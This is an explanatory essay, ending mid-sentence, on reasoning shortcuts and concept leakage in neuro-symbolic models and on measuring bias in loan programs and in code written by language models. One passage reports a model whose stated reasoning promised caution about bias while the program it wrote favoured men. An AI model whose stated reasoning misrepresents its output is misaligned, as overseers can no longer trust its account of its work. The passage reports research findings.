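People who read the bank's program tend to take its terms at face value. This is fairly safe for debt and income, because an employee can look up where the figures come from. But "stability" is only the name a designer gave to a network's output. If the bank trained the network only to help the program predict repayment, the network could be detecting fluent English instead. Researchers call the link between a concept's name and what the network detects the concept's grounding. Premise 3 holds only if the grounding is correct.

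The problem arises when a network has to find the concepts in a photograph or a letter. Most of the game and control programs described so far avoid it by starting from ready-made numbers.

### Right decisions from wrong concepts

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, use the example of a self-driving car that has to stop for pedestrians and red lights:

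```
pedestrian, red_light = network(photo)
if pedestrian or red_light:  stop
else:                        go
```

Designers usually train such a system only on photographs and the correct decisions, because labeling every pedestrian and traffic light is expensive. Suppose the network reports every pedestrian as a red light and every red light as a pedestrian. The car still stops whenever it should, so checking its decisions on any number of photographs could not reveal the mistake.

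This can be put more exactly. Let g stand for the true concepts in a photograph x, such as (1, 0) for a pedestrian and no red light. The network f reports the concepts f(x), and the program β turns them into a decision. The grounding is correct if f(x) = g for every photograph. A reasoning shortcut is a network for which β(f(x)) = β(g) throughout the training data, although f(x) differs from g for some photographs. (The published definition uses probabilities instead of fixed answers.)

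Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, worked out how many such solutions a task allows. They treat the network as a mapping from true combinations of concepts to reported ones. If the data include every combination, the number of mappings that get every decision right is

∏ |S_y|^|S_y|, multiplied over all decisions y

where |S_y| is the number of combinations that lead to decision y. In the driving example, only one combination leads to "go", so the network has to report it correctly. Three combinations lead to "stop", and the network can report each of them as any of the three. That makes 1 × 3³ = 27 mappings, of which 26 are wrong. The table shows the correct mapping and two of the wrong ones.

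| In the photograph | Correct network | Swapped network | Merged network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | neither | neither | neither |
| Pedestrian only | pedestrian | red light | red light |
| Red light only | red light | pedestrian | red light |
| Both | both | both | red light |

The number of mappings that get every decision right grows quickly with the number of concepts. If a decision depends on whether an odd number of three yes/no concepts are true, there are 65,536 such mappings.

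A wrong mapping causes no mistakes until somebody changes the program. Suppose engineers want to use the car as an ambulance that may drive through red lights, so they delete `red_light` from the second line. With the correct network, the ambulance now stops only for pedestrians. With the swapped network, the remaining term detects red lights, so the ambulance stops for red lights but not for pedestrians. With the merged network, it never stops. In both faulty cases, the engineers removed the reaction to pedestrians because they trusted the name `red_light`.

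A formal proof would not protect them. An engineer could prove that the car always stops when `pedestrian` is true, and the proof would be just as valid for the swapped network. The record of the car's reasons would also be wrong, listing a red light each time the car stopped for a pedestrian.

Reinforcement learning has the same problem. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026), an introduction to the subject, gives the example of an agent that has to collect a pickaxe and a gem before it goes to a door. It can collect them in either order, so it can earn the full reward even if its network mistakes each object for the other. The mistake would matter if a later task required only the gem.

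### Measuring decisions and concepts separately

The 2023 experiments by Marconato and colleagues tested whether networks learn such shortcuts in practice. They used three methods of training a network together with fixed rules. DeepProbLog adds up the probabilities of all the concept combinations that lead to each decision. The other two, Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks, penalise the network when its outputs break the rules.

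In one test, a system had to add two handwritten digits from pictures. It was told only the correct sums, and the data included every possible pair of digits. The researchers trained networks with each method until 30 per method gave nearly perfect answers. Depending on the method, between 83% and 100% of these had learned a shortcut. A single network processed both digits together, so it could, for example, report them in the wrong order without changing the sum. When the researchers made the network process each digit separately, none of the successful networks had a shortcut.

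Separate processing was not enough for the systems to read digits correctly when the training data left out some combinations. In the next test, the training data contained only 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. The three methods had F1 scores of 85.1, 99.3 and 98.1 out of 100 for the sums. None scored above 0.3 for the digits themselves, so they got most sums right while misreading nearly every digit.

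The most realistic test used photographs from real driving, with 21 yes/no concepts and four possible actions (drive forward, stop, turn left or turn right). The researchers used DeepProbLog, which guarantees that every decision follows the rules.

| What the network learned from | Actions (F1) | Concepts (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct actions | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Correct actions, with a penalty for using few concept values | 72.1 | 48.1 |
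| Correct actions and concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| Concept labels only | 64.8 | 60.3 |

An engineer who judged the systems only by their actions would choose one of the first two, although their concepts are the least reliable. Shortcuts don't cause all the errors. Even with labels, the concept score was only about 60, so some concepts must be hard to recognise or badly labelled. For left turns, many labels marked the relevant concepts as absent when they were present.

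Marconato and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 introduction that it is hard to tell how common shortcuts are outside research benchmarks. They also note that shortcuts don't matter to users who need only accurate decisions that follow the rules. But people who want to edit a program, or find out why it made a decision, also need its concepts to be correct.

### Ruling out the wrong mappings

The next table applies the counting method to some possible remedies in the driving example.

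| Remedy | Mappings left, including the correct one |
|---|---|
| None | 27 |
| Concept labels for one of the three "stop" combinations | 9 |
| Concept labels for two of them | 3 |
| Concept labels for all three | 1 |
| A second decision that depends only on pedestrians | 4 |
| Reconstruction of the photograph from the concepts | 6 |
| Reconstruction, and labels for one "stop" combination | 2 |
| Separate processing of each concept | 1 |

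**Concept labels** are the most direct remedy, but a flexible network can identify the concepts correctly in labelled combinations and still get them wrong in others, so ruling out every shortcut may require labels for all combinations. The 21 concepts in the driving photographs have about 2.1 million combinations, although the rules exclude many of them. In the test with even and odd digits, adding concept labels alone raised the concept score to 21.5 for one method and left it below 1 for the other two. Combining labels with reconstruction and the penalty for using few concept values gave scores of 96.2, 47.2 and 98.5. The bank could ask employees to rate the stability described in a few hundred statements, but those ratings would provide little information about unusual kinds of work missing from the sample.

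A version that needs fewer labels gives the network a few labelled examples of each concept to compare with new inputs. In theory, this can remove as many shortcuts as full labelling if the network represents examples of the same concept similarly. That condition may hold for digits, but the 2026 introduction lists both this method and ordinary concept labels as unable to prevent every shortcut in the driving photographs.

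Training on **several tasks** that share the same concepts can rule out wrong mappings. Suppose the car must also sound a warning whenever there is a pedestrian. The swapped network would now sound it at red lights, so training would reject that network. Only four mappings remain, and the three wrong ones make mistakes only about red lights in photographs that also contain a pedestrian. In the 2023 experiments, networks that learned only to add handwritten digits had a concept score of 0.0 with all three methods. Networks that learned only to multiply scored between 37.6 and 78.1, and those that learned both scored at least 98.3.

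The second task has to distinguish concepts that the first does not. Suppose the training data contain only 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A network could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. Multiplying 4 by 5 rules this out, because the network would get 18 instead of 20. But a network that reads 4 as 5 and 5 as 4 gets both the sum and the product right. The example 5 + 5 = 10 would expose that mistake, so here extra data would help more than another task. If the bank had the records, it could train its stability score to predict how long applicants stay in their jobs as well as whether they repay.

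Designers can also **add a rule**. If the program states that a light is never red and green at once, a network that reports a pedestrian as a red light breaks the rule whenever a photograph shows a pedestrian near a green light. This works only if the training data contain such photographs. Somebody must also think of a true rule that separates the two concepts, and some tasks, such as arithmetic, have no useful rule to add.

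**Separate processing** leaves only the correct mapping in the driving example. When there is neither a pedestrian nor a red light, the car must go, so both detectors have to output "no". When there is only a pedestrian, one detector has to output "yes", and only the pedestrian detector can react. The same holds for red lights. But engineers need to know which part of the photograph to send to which detector. Software that finds objects in images can help but makes mistakes of its own. It is even harder to see how the bank could separate the part of a written statement that shows how stable the applicant's work is from the part that shows how fluent their English is.

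**Reconstruction** requires a second network to rebuild the photograph from the reported concepts. This rules out the merged network, which reports a pedestrian and a red light in the same way, so the second network would lack the information to draw the right one. It does not rule out the swapped network, because the second network can learn to draw a pedestrian whenever it receives "red light". Rebuilding a whole street scene is also very difficult. Even with digits, in the even and odd test, reconstruction did not improve the concepts, and it lowered the score of Logic Tensor Networks for the sums from 98.1 to 76.3.

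If no remedy removes all the shortcuts, designers can still find out which concepts are doubtful. A method called bears trains a group of networks, usually five to ten, and encourages them to find different solutions. Shown a pedestrian, one network may report a pedestrian and another a red light, while all of them agree about green lights. Averaging their answers gives a confident result for green lights and an uncertain one for the other two concepts. The engineers then know not to rely on the name `red_light`, and can spend their labeling budget on the photographs where the networks disagree. However, they have to train several networks, and the concepts remain wrong until somebody labels them.

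A single network often cannot express this kind of doubt, because most systems estimate the probability of each concept independently. If such a network cannot distinguish a pedestrian from a red light, it gives each a probability of 50%. The program then calculates a 25% chance that neither is present, and the car might drive on, although there is certainly a reason to stop. A newer method, NeSyDM, avoids this by using one network to predict the concepts step by step, so that each prediction can depend on earlier ones. Marconato and colleagues report that its uncertainty estimates are at least as good as those of bears.

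Engineers could also let the network learn its own concepts and name them afterwards by comparing them with a labelled sample. This would repair the swapped network, because the engineers could exchange the two names, but not the merged one, which has no separate signal for pedestrians. The same labelled sample is the best test of any concept, since it shows directly how often the network is right. Before training, a tool called countrss can estimate how many shortcuts a task allows.

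### When the search also chooses the rules

So far the rules have been fixed and correct, but in many hybrid systems the search looks for the rules while the network learns the concepts. Both can then be wrong and still fit the training data. Suppose a system must determine whether the sum of two digits is odd (1) or even (0), and its training data contain no even digit followed by an odd one. The network could output 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd digit, and the search could find the rule "subtract the second number from the first". This rule gives the right answer for every pair in the data, but gives −1 for an even digit followed by an odd one.

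The 2026 introduction calls these joint reasoning shortcuts. They can far outnumber ordinary shortcuts, although some only rename the concepts and adjust the rules to match. Concept labels help less than when the rules are fixed, because the search may still find the wrong rule for correct concepts. So if the bank lets a search write its program while the stability network is still learning, it has to check both the program and the network. It would be safer to train the network on labelled statements first and then search for the rules.

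### Extra information in a correct concept

Even an accurate concept can carry information that its name does not suggest. Suppose the bank gives applicants points and adds 100 times the network's job-stability score to each total. The network gives 0.79 to homeowners with stable jobs and 0.71 to tenants whose jobs are just as stable. An employee who checks the scores would agree that all these applicants have stable jobs. But the homeowners get eight more points than the tenants, even though the program has no term for owning a home. Researchers call this leakage. The same small differences could also hint at an applicant's sex or race.

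Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, give a medical example. A system recommends cancer treatment from biopsy images, using concepts such as grade, which describes how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but the system has no concept for this. The network may then learn to include any signs of spread in the score for grade, because this improves the recommendations. A doctor who reads or corrects the score would not know that it also reflects signs of spread.

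The training method affects how much leaks. Systems with a concept bottleneck often learn concepts and decisions at the same time by minimising

λ × (concept error) + (decision error)

With a high λ, accurate concepts matter most. With a low one, the network can reduce the total error by putting anything useful for the decision into the concept scores. Parisini and colleagues showed this in an experiment with two yes/no concepts and the rule "yes if either is true", the same rule as in the driving example. They trained three systems and looked at the scores for the first concept:

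- In the first system, the network learned the concepts separately from the decisions and passed on only yes or no. Before this rounding, its scores were mostly close to 0 or 1, apart from a group near 0.5 where it was uncertain.
- In the second, λ was 1 and the program received the exact scores. These now also varied with the other concept and with the correct decision.
- In the third, λ was 0.01. The score for the first concept was a very strong predictor of both the second concept and the decision, and the pattern of scores looked more like the decision than like the concept it was named after.

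The researchers measure leakage by how much information a score provides about the decision. Suppose the four combinations of pedestrians and red lights are equally common. Knowing whether there is a red light then provides 0.31 of the 0.81 bits needed to determine whether the car should stop. If the `red_light` score provides more than 0.31 bits, it must contain information about something besides the red light, probably pedestrians. A similar comparison shows whether one concept's score contains too much information about another concept. Both comparisons require a sample of cases in which someone has labeled the true concepts.

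The simplest countermeasure is to pass on only yes or no. The original loan program does something similar by testing only whether the stability score is above 0.7. Scores of 0.71 and 0.79 have the same effect, so the homeowners gain nothing. Passing on only yes or no may not be enough by itself, since *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) reports that some leakage, though weaker, remains even with yes/no concepts. If the bank trained the network on repayment, for example, the network could still put doubtful tenants just below 0.7 and doubtful homeowners just above it. Parisini and colleagues say that leakage is impossible if the network passes on only yes or no and also learns its concepts without seeing the decisions.

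Other countermeasures make leakage less useful. Designers can add missing concepts, such as whether a cancer has spread, or give concept labels more weight in training. They can also allow a more complex program, because if the program is too simple to express the right rule, the network can put the missing part into its scores. A very short program may therefore be easy to read because the network handles the difficult part of the decision.

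All this can reduce accuracy. Concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a list of numbers, often predict as well as ordinary networks. Parisini and colleagues found that this accuracy comes mainly from extra information in those lists and argued that the models still trade readability for performance.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that leakage does not necessarily make a system less interpretable. One model in its experiments had 22 named concepts and 500 unnamed numbers, and was no less interpretable by the usual measures. Experts can also still correct the concepts of leaky models if designers train the models to respond to corrections. The paper also argues that the objection to leakage is too vague to test when the list of concepts is incomplete. This is a reasonable defence of systems that people use mainly for their accuracy,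 but it is less persuasive for the bank. An employee who wants to know why a tenant lost eight points needs to find the reason in the program, and 500 unnamed numbers would not provide it.

### Concepts from pretrained models

Labels are expensive, so many designers now get them from models already trained on huge collections of images and text. Some systems use CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a description such as "a red light". Others use a model to determine whether an object is present and where it is. A smaller network then learns to reproduce these models' outputs.

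Such models are likely to have better grounding. To match millions of pictures with their captions, a model probably has to distinguish colours, shapes and common objects, much as it would to learn many tasks with shared concepts. A model trained on many captions about pedestrians and traffic lights is unlikely to swap the two.

In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) tested three systems of this kind on three datasets and compared their concepts with human labels. The pretrained models' answers could differ considerably from these labels, even when experts had written the descriptions. The systems often made correct decisions from poor concepts, as the self-driving car did with its swapped network.

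More accurate concepts were not reliably better in other ways either. Debole and colleagues also checked for leakage by predicting the decision from the concepts that should be least relevant to it. If this prediction works better with the network's scores than with the true concepts, the scores contain information that the true concepts do not. In their example, a system tells male from female celebrities. Its score for "young" could be correct and still contain the name of a basketball team in the picture, because the name helps to identify men. Checking only whether the system recognises young people would not reveal this.

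Since these tests date from early 2025, newer models may well recognise more concepts correctly. But in August 2026 Marconato and colleagues still advised caution. They cite Wüst and colleagues (2025), who found that pretrained models can get even basic visual concepts wrong. They also cite Stein and colleagues (2025), who asked language models to produce the concepts for a task and a program that used them. Some of the concepts did not match the input, although the final answers were highly accurate.

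A bank that used a language model to rate applicants' stability would probably get a more sensible score than it would from a network trained only on repayment, because the language model has already been trained on text that uses the word "stability". The bank could also ask the model narrower questions, which are easier to check. It would still need people to answer the same questions for a sample of applicants, and it would need to compare the model's errors for fluent and less fluent writers.

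## Which biases a program shows and which it hides

Suppose every term in the bank's program means what its name says. An employee can then find an unfair factor by reading the program, provided that the factor appears as a term. The following program could treat women worse than men in several ways, but only one of them is plain from the text:

```
points = 0
if applicant.sex == "female":    points -= 1
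if applicant.career_gap > 1:     points -= 2
points += 4 * network(applicant.statement)
if points >= 2:  approve
else:            refuse
```

The second line names a protected attribute, a property that the decision is not supposed to depend on. Anyone who reads the line can see whom it harms and how many points they lose. The bank would have to run the program on real applications to find out how many decisions the line changes, because losing a point changes the decision only for women who would otherwise just reach the cut-off.

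The third line takes two points from anyone who has been out of work for more than a year. If 30% of female applicants and 5% of male applicants have such a gap, women lose these points six times as often as men. The career gap is then a proxy, a quantity that can stand in for the protected attribute. The line is easy to read, but the program doesn't contain the two percentages. An employee who thinks of parental leave might suspect a problem, but would still need the bank's records to confirm it.

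The fourth line shows only how much the network's score counts. Because of leakage, even an accurate score for job stability might be slightly lower for people who mention part-time work.

Bias can also come from the records used in the search. Suppose the bank's loan officers used to refuse women when they would have approved men with the same applications, and the search looked for the program that best matched their decisions. Subtracting a point from women's scores would make the program more accurate on those records. The code doesn't show what the search was trying to predict, so a reader could mistake the officers' prejudice for evidence about repayment. Predicting actual repayment would be better, but the bank doesn't know whether the people it refused would have repaid.

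Finally, a person or a language model wrote the program, and included a term for career gaps but perhaps overlooked ten years of punctual rent payments. Readers can question the terms they see, but they are less likely to notice a missing term that would have helped some applicants.

### Protected attributes in generated code

Language models can write programs like this one, and several research groups have tested how often the models include protected attributes. In *FairCoder*, Du, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked 11 models, including GPT-4o, for functions that score people for 540 occupations, 320 university subjects and 95 medical treatments. Each prompt contained an example function that used only relevant qualities, such as a doctor's medical knowledge, followed by the heading of a new function and a shuffled list of the available attributes, some of them protected.

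The researchers' software analyzed the programs without running them. It searched for a condition on a protected attribute followed by a change in the score, such as an extra point for applicants whose parents have a PhD. On a sample of 200 programs, its results matched human readers' judgments 96% of the time. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to find the biased programs, its answers matched those judgments only 68% of the time.

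The table shows how often the generated programs used each attribute, averaged over the 11 models.

| Decision | Share of programs that used the attribute |
|---|---|
| Hiring | gender 20%, age 19%, race 13% |
| University admission | gender 44%, parents' income 36%, parents' degree 23%, race 9% |
| Medical treatment | gender 37%, patient's income 27%, insurance 27%, race 23% |

How often programs use an attribute does not show how one-sidedly they use it. Most models favoured women in admissions, and the GPT models sometimes wrote in the code that extra points for women would promote diversity. Hiring programs that used age mostly favoured the young. All the models gave more points to applicants whose parents had advanced degrees, and most favoured applicants from rich families. Du and colleagues conclude that models have learned to avoid the best-known forms of bias but do less to avoid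 bias based on age and social class.

A FairScore combines these results as R + E − R × E, where R is the share of programs that leave the attribute out and E measures how evenly the other programs divide points between groups. The score runs from 0 to 1, and the models averaged between 0.63 and 0.93. Anyone who looked only at GPT-4o's average of 0.86 would miss that 40% of its admission programs used parents' income.

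Other researchers run the code. They create two people who differ only in a protected attribute and compare the results. If f is the program, p the protected attribute and x everything else, the program is biased when

f(x, p) ≠ f(x, p′)

for two values p and p′. Rabbi, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code*, applied this test to programs for 343 tasks, such as deciding who is suitable for a job, a licence or a university award. One program for choosing journalists accepted anyone with a journalism degree except transgender people. The test exposed this by giving the program several candidates with the same degree and different genders.

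Four language models wrote five programs for each task. The share of working programs that failed the test for at least one attribute was 61% for GPT-3.5, 40% for Google's codechat-bison, 36% for Claude 3 Haiku and 28% for CodeLlama. The rates depend on the settings. When the researchers made CodeLlama's output less random, its rate rose from 28% to 65%, while codechat-bison's fell from 40% to 19%.

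These totals include attributes that some people would consider relevant. For GPT-3.5, education, employment status and age each affected about a third of the programs, compared with about a fifth for race. A bank may have good reasons to ask whether an applicant has a job, so when the test shows that a program uses employment status, people still have to decide whether it should.

In *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models*, Chen, Tang and Storer (2026) used the same kind of test on real records. GPT-4o and Gemini wrote programs to predict credit risk, whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, and whether a defendant will reoffend. The researchers ran each program on every person in the data, changed one protected attribute, and ran it again. They counted a program as biased if the result changed for more than 10% of people. The table gives the number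 of biased programs out of 100. The last three columns show the results when GPT-4o had help, and the next two subsections explain that help.

| Prediction and attribute | Gemini | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with reasoning | With reasoning and examples | With a reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit: sex | 32 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Income: age | 100 | 99 | 89 | 6 | 47 |
| Income: sex | 84 | 78 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
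| Income: marital status | 93 | 93 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Income: race | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reoffending: age | 75 | 82 | 82 | 7 | 4 |
| Reoffending: sex | 69 | 74 | 21 | 0 | 1 |
| Reoffending: race | 20 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Race again had little effect, but a small change in the prompt raised the number of programs for predicting reoffending that were biased by race from 7 to 80. The researchers had asked the model which attributes it would need before showing it the list. Telling the model to use every available attribute also raised the number of credit programs biased by sex from 21 to 62.

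The 10% limit is a compromise that Chen and colleagues based loosely on an American employment guideline, and they say that no theory gives a definite threshold. A program could change its answer because of sex for more than 2,400 of the 26,904 people in the income data and still count as unbiased.

Reading a program's code and running it can miss different biases. Suppose a program deducts a point from a woman's score only if she earns less than 12,000. A test that runs the program will miss this unless it includes a woman with such a low income, but software that reads every line should find it. That software detects only the patterns its designers expected, however, so it may miss a program that rejects women without using a score. The published rates therefore can't be compared directly. Most of the models also date from 2023 to 2025, so current ones may do better or worse.

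### Does reasoning make the code fairer?

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?*, gave the FairCoder tasks to nine open models, with and without written reasoning before the code, and used the same software to read the programs. The share of programs that gave different scores to different groups was 64% without reasoning and 40% with it. Medical programs were the most biased in both cases, at 81% and 54%.

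Most of this improvement came from four models whose code also got worse. Their average rate of biased programs fell from about 68% to 21%, but their scores also fell on PyLint, a tool that checks Python code for errors and poor style. Llama 2's score fell from 0.80 to 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the other five models, the average rate of biased programs fell only from 61% to 56%. Sun and colleagues suggest that reasoning about fairness interferes with a model's ability to write good code. The bias-checking software may also have found fewer biased lines because some programs were incomplete or badly formed.

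Rabbi and colleagues got nearly the opposite result. They told their models to think step by step and consider the condition carefully to ensure fairness. The rate of biased programs rose from 61% to 73% for GPT-3.5 and from 40% to 56% for codechat-bison. It fell slightly for CodeLlama, though the drop could be chance. The figures for Claude 3 Haiku with reasoning match figures without reasoning elsewhere in the study in every category, so they may be a copying error.

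In experiments by Chen and colleagues, reasoning nearly eliminated bias by sex and marital status in the income programs but made little difference to bias by age. Their prompt told the model to list the attributes it needed and those it should avoid, and to give reasons for both. This more specific prompt may work better than a general request for fairness, although the three studies also used different models and tasks.

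A model's reasoning is a poor guide to the code it writes. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, a model wrote that it should be cautious about bias and make sure the code did not disadvantage certain groups. Its program then gave an extra point to men and to anyone whose race was recorded as "minority" or "underrepresented". A bank that saved only the model's explanation would have a record of its concern about bias but not the biased line, which is easy to find in the program.

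Models can show the same biases when they write the tests that engineers use to check a program. Du and colleagues asked 11 models to write test cases for functions that measure personality, illness or social status. Nine had lower FairScores for these tests than for their programs. When asked to invent a person at high risk of HIV, the models often described a Black man. If a bank let one model write both its lending program and the tests, both might contain the same stereotype.

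### Keeping protected attributes out

The simplest instruction in these studies was the most effective. When Chen and colleagues told the models what a protected attribute is and which one to consider, the models left that attribute out, and none of their programs counted as biased for any attribute or dataset. Three worked examples with reasoning were almost as effective, with at most seven biased programs in 100. A reviewing model that received the measured bias and asked for up to five revisions also did well, except with age in the income task.

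General appeals to fairness were less useful. Rabbi and colleagues had GPT-3.5 play all the roles in a software team, from the engineer who lists the requirements to the tester. About 24% of the programs were biased. Adding "You should consider fairness to avoid social bias" to every role raised the share to 31%. Removing the requirements engineer and the tester raised it to 37%, so it probably helps to have someone decide which attributes matter before anyone writes code.

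The researchers then built a system that makes this decision explicitly. One agent reads the task and marks each attribute as required or restricted, restricting anything the task does not clearly need. Other agents check the program against this list and rewrite it. After three rounds, the rate of biased programs had fallen from 48% to 17%. Most of the remaining cases involved employment status, which the reviewing agent seems to have accepted because it is closely related to income. These figures come from one program per task, so small differences may be due to chance.

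Sun and colleagues intervene earlier, in the reasoning. Their method, ProbeDebias, adds a sentence to the model's reasoning saying that the reasoning is biased, then measures how easily the model could have predicted that sentence. If it was easy to predict, a second model rewrites the reasoning before the first writes the program. On FairCoder tasks, this reduced the rate of biased programs from 56% to 9%, with almost no loss of code quality. On 32 tasks from another benchmark, with unfamiliar attributes such as religion, the rate fell only from 60% to 54%. The detector had trained on other models' reasoning about the same FairCoder tasks, so the FairCoder result probably overstates how well the method would work on a bank's own problem.

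An easier option for the bank is to remove the applicant's sex from the records, as it would the postcode. Every program then passes a test that changes only the applicant's sex.

### Why this test misses proxies

If a program never reads the protected attribute p, then f(x, p) and f(x, p′) are the same calculation, so a test that compares their results will find no bias, whatever else the program uses. A neural network that does not receive the applicant's sex would pass for the same reason, so a model does not have to be readable to pass.

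The test changes a person's sex and keeps everything else the same, including their career gap, so it can't reveal bias that comes from penalising gaps. If women in the bank's records have more career gaps than men, a line that penalises gaps will refuse more women. Rabbi and colleagues and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their methods can miss such proxies. The perfect results for models that Chen and colleagues had told about protected attributes therefore show only that the programs stopped using those attributes directly, not that men and women would get loans equally often.

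Changing only one property is also difficult when the program depends on a written statement. An employee can replace "female" with "male" in a form, but a person's sex might affect which jobs they describe in the statement, how long they stayed in those jobs and what words they choose. Changing the name at the top of the statement would test only whether the network reacts to names.

### Calculating fairness from a program and a population

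To find the effect of a proxy, the bank must know who is likely to apply. Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness as a Program Property*, treat fairness as something that software can prove or disprove, like the absence of divisions by zero. The proof needs the decision program, a model of the population and a definition of fairness. Their example is a hiring program:

```
if   college_rank <= 5:                 hire
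elif experience - college_rank > -5:    hire
else:                                   do not hire
```

A lower rank means a better college. An applicant from the 25th-ranked college needs more than 20 years of experience, and one from the 30th needs more than 25. The program never reads the applicant's ethnicity.

The population model is a second short program that generates imaginary applicants. About 16% belong to a minority. College ranks vary around an average of 25 with a standard deviation of 10, but the model adds five places for members of the minority. Experience averages ten years, with a standard deviation of five, in both groups. The definition of fairness is

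P(hired | minority) / P(hired | majority) > 1 − ε

With ε = 0.1, the company must hire minority applicants at more than 90% of the rate for everyone else.

Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying Program Bias*, present FairSquare, a tool that checks this:

1. It translates both programs into one logical formula that describes, for example, every majority applicant who gets hired.
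2. Each applicant is a point in a space with three dimensions: ethnicity, college rank and experience. The formula describes a region of that space.
3. The tool fills the region with boxes that do not overlap. The probability of an applicant falling into a box is easy to calculate, and the sum over all the boxes is a lower bound on the probability of the whole region.
4. It does the same for the space outside the region, which gives an upper bound.
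5. It adds smaller and smaller boxes until the bounds are close enough to show whether the ratio is above or below 0.9.

FairSquare proved that the hiring program fails the fairness requirement. FairSquare's bounds are certain for the given population model, whereas testing the program on a random sample of applicants would give only an estimate. Under that model, the program hires about 18.6% of majority applicants and 9.0% of minority applicants, a ratio of 0.48. A test that changed only ethnicity would have found no difference.

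The researchers saw that the program gave too much weight to college rank, so they multiplied experience by five in the second test. Someone from the 25th-ranked college now needs more than four years of experience, and someone from the 30th needs more than five. FairSquare proved that this version passes, but the new program also hires about 87% of majority applicants and 82% of minority applicants. If a company could hire only as many people as before, it would have to raise the cut-off. The ratio would then fall to about 0.71, and the program would fail again despite the greater weight on experience. Much of the improvement therefore comes from hiring more people.

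The verdict also depends on the population model. If minority applicants' colleges ranked half a place lower on average instead of five places, the original program would hire them at 94% of the majority's rate and pass. If the minority also had less experience, perhaps because of past discrimination, the revised program could fail. Albarghouthi and colleagues suggest that a government agency could publish a population model based on census data, which companies would have to check their programs against. But a bank's applicants may differ considerably from the general population, and a model based only on its past applicants would leave out people who never applied because they expected to be refused.

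The choice of definition matters as much. A stricter version compares only qualified minority applicants with other qualified applicants, so rejecting people who cannot do the job doesn't count as bias, but somebody has to decide who is qualified. If the company used its managers' past judgements and those were biased, the hiring could still be unfair even though the proof was correct. Another definition requires similar people to get the same result with high probability, so somebody has to define "similar". It is also harder to check, because the software has to analyse two runs of the program at once.

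Albarghouthi and colleagues used FairSquare on decision trees, linear classifiers and small neural networks that other software had trained on real data. The tool can therefore check a model that people cannot read, as long as it can translate the model into formulas. The program in the hiring example was short and readable, so once FairSquare had proved it unfair, the researchers could read it and find a likely cause, the weight on college rank. They note that software may struggle to explain in readable terms why a program accepts 40% of one group and 70% of another.

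The bank's network is harder to include because a full proof would need formulas for the whole network and a model of the statements that different groups write. The bank could instead add the stability score to the population model as one more number and estimate from a sample how it varies among men and women. This would show whether the score contributes to a difference in approval rates, but not what in the statements causes the difference.

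A tool that accepts both trees and networks could also help the bank choose between a hybrid system and an ordinary network. The bank would train both on the same records and use the tool to compare their approval rates for men and women at similar accuracy. It could also include a network trained to obey logical rules about fairness. The four studies of generated code do not make this comparison. They measure how language models behave when writing programs, so they give the bank no reason to expect that replacing its network with a hybrid would make its lending fairer.

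## Removing a factor from a decision

Premise 4 assumes that the bank can remove an unwanted factor once it has found it, but "removing a factor" can mean several things. An employee can delete a variable, such as the applicant's sex, from a rule. They can replace part of the program with a constant, so that a test always passes or always fails. They can try to remove all of the factor's influence, including its influence through other quantities. Or they can take the factor out of the records and run the search again to find a new program.

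### A postcode example

Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans, 500 from group A and 500 from group B. A flag marks applicants with certain postcodes, including 400 members of group A and 100 members of group B. The search has found this program:

```
if applicant.group == "A" or applicant.flag:  refuse
else:                                         approve
```

The table shows how many people the program refuses before and after some possible edits.

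| Edit | Group A refused | Group B refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 20% |
| Delete the group term | 80% | 20% |
| Replace the flag with "false" | 100% | 0% |
| Do both | 0% | 0% |

If the employee removed only the group term, the program would pass a test that changes only the applicant's group, but it would still refuse members of group A four times as often. Replacing the flag with "false" but keeping the group term would help only group B. The gap closes when the employee makes both edits.

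How much the bank loses by dropping the flag depends on how many flagged applicants fail to repay. If 25% fail, approving all 500 of them gives the bank 375 good loans and 125 bad ones. If a bad loan loses as much as five good loans earn, the bank loses what 250 good loans would earn. But if only 5% fail, the bank gets 475 good loans and 25 bad ones, which leaves it ahead by the profit on 350 good loans, so it should have dropped the flag anyway.

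The effect of deleting a term also depends on the rest of the rule. If the program refused people who were in group A *and* had the flag, deleting the group term would extend the refusals to the 100 members of group B who have the flag. Deleting the flag term would extend them to everyone in group A.

Both edits work only on terms that appear in the program. Suppose the program also refuses anyone whose written statement gets a low score from a network, and that 300 members of group A and 50 members of group B get low scores. After both edits, the program still refuses 60% of group A and 10% of group B. The employee could also replace the score with a constant, but the bank would then lose whatever the network had learned about repayment. Editing the program cannot remove only the information about group membership, because that information is inside the network.

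### Measuring the use of a proxy

In 2012 the American retailer Target drew criticism for inferring from customers' purchases which of them were pregnant and advertising baby products to them. *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for finding and removing this kind of inference. The method examines every intermediate computation, meaning any part of a program that produces a value used by the rest. A part is a proxy use if it is closely associated with a protected attribute, such as pregnancy, and also affects the output.

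They measure the association by

1 − [H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)] / H(X, Z)

where X is the result of the part and Z is the protected attribute. H(X, Z) is the total uncertainty about both, and H(X|Z) is the uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Z. The measure is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if each reveals the other exactly.

The influence of the part is

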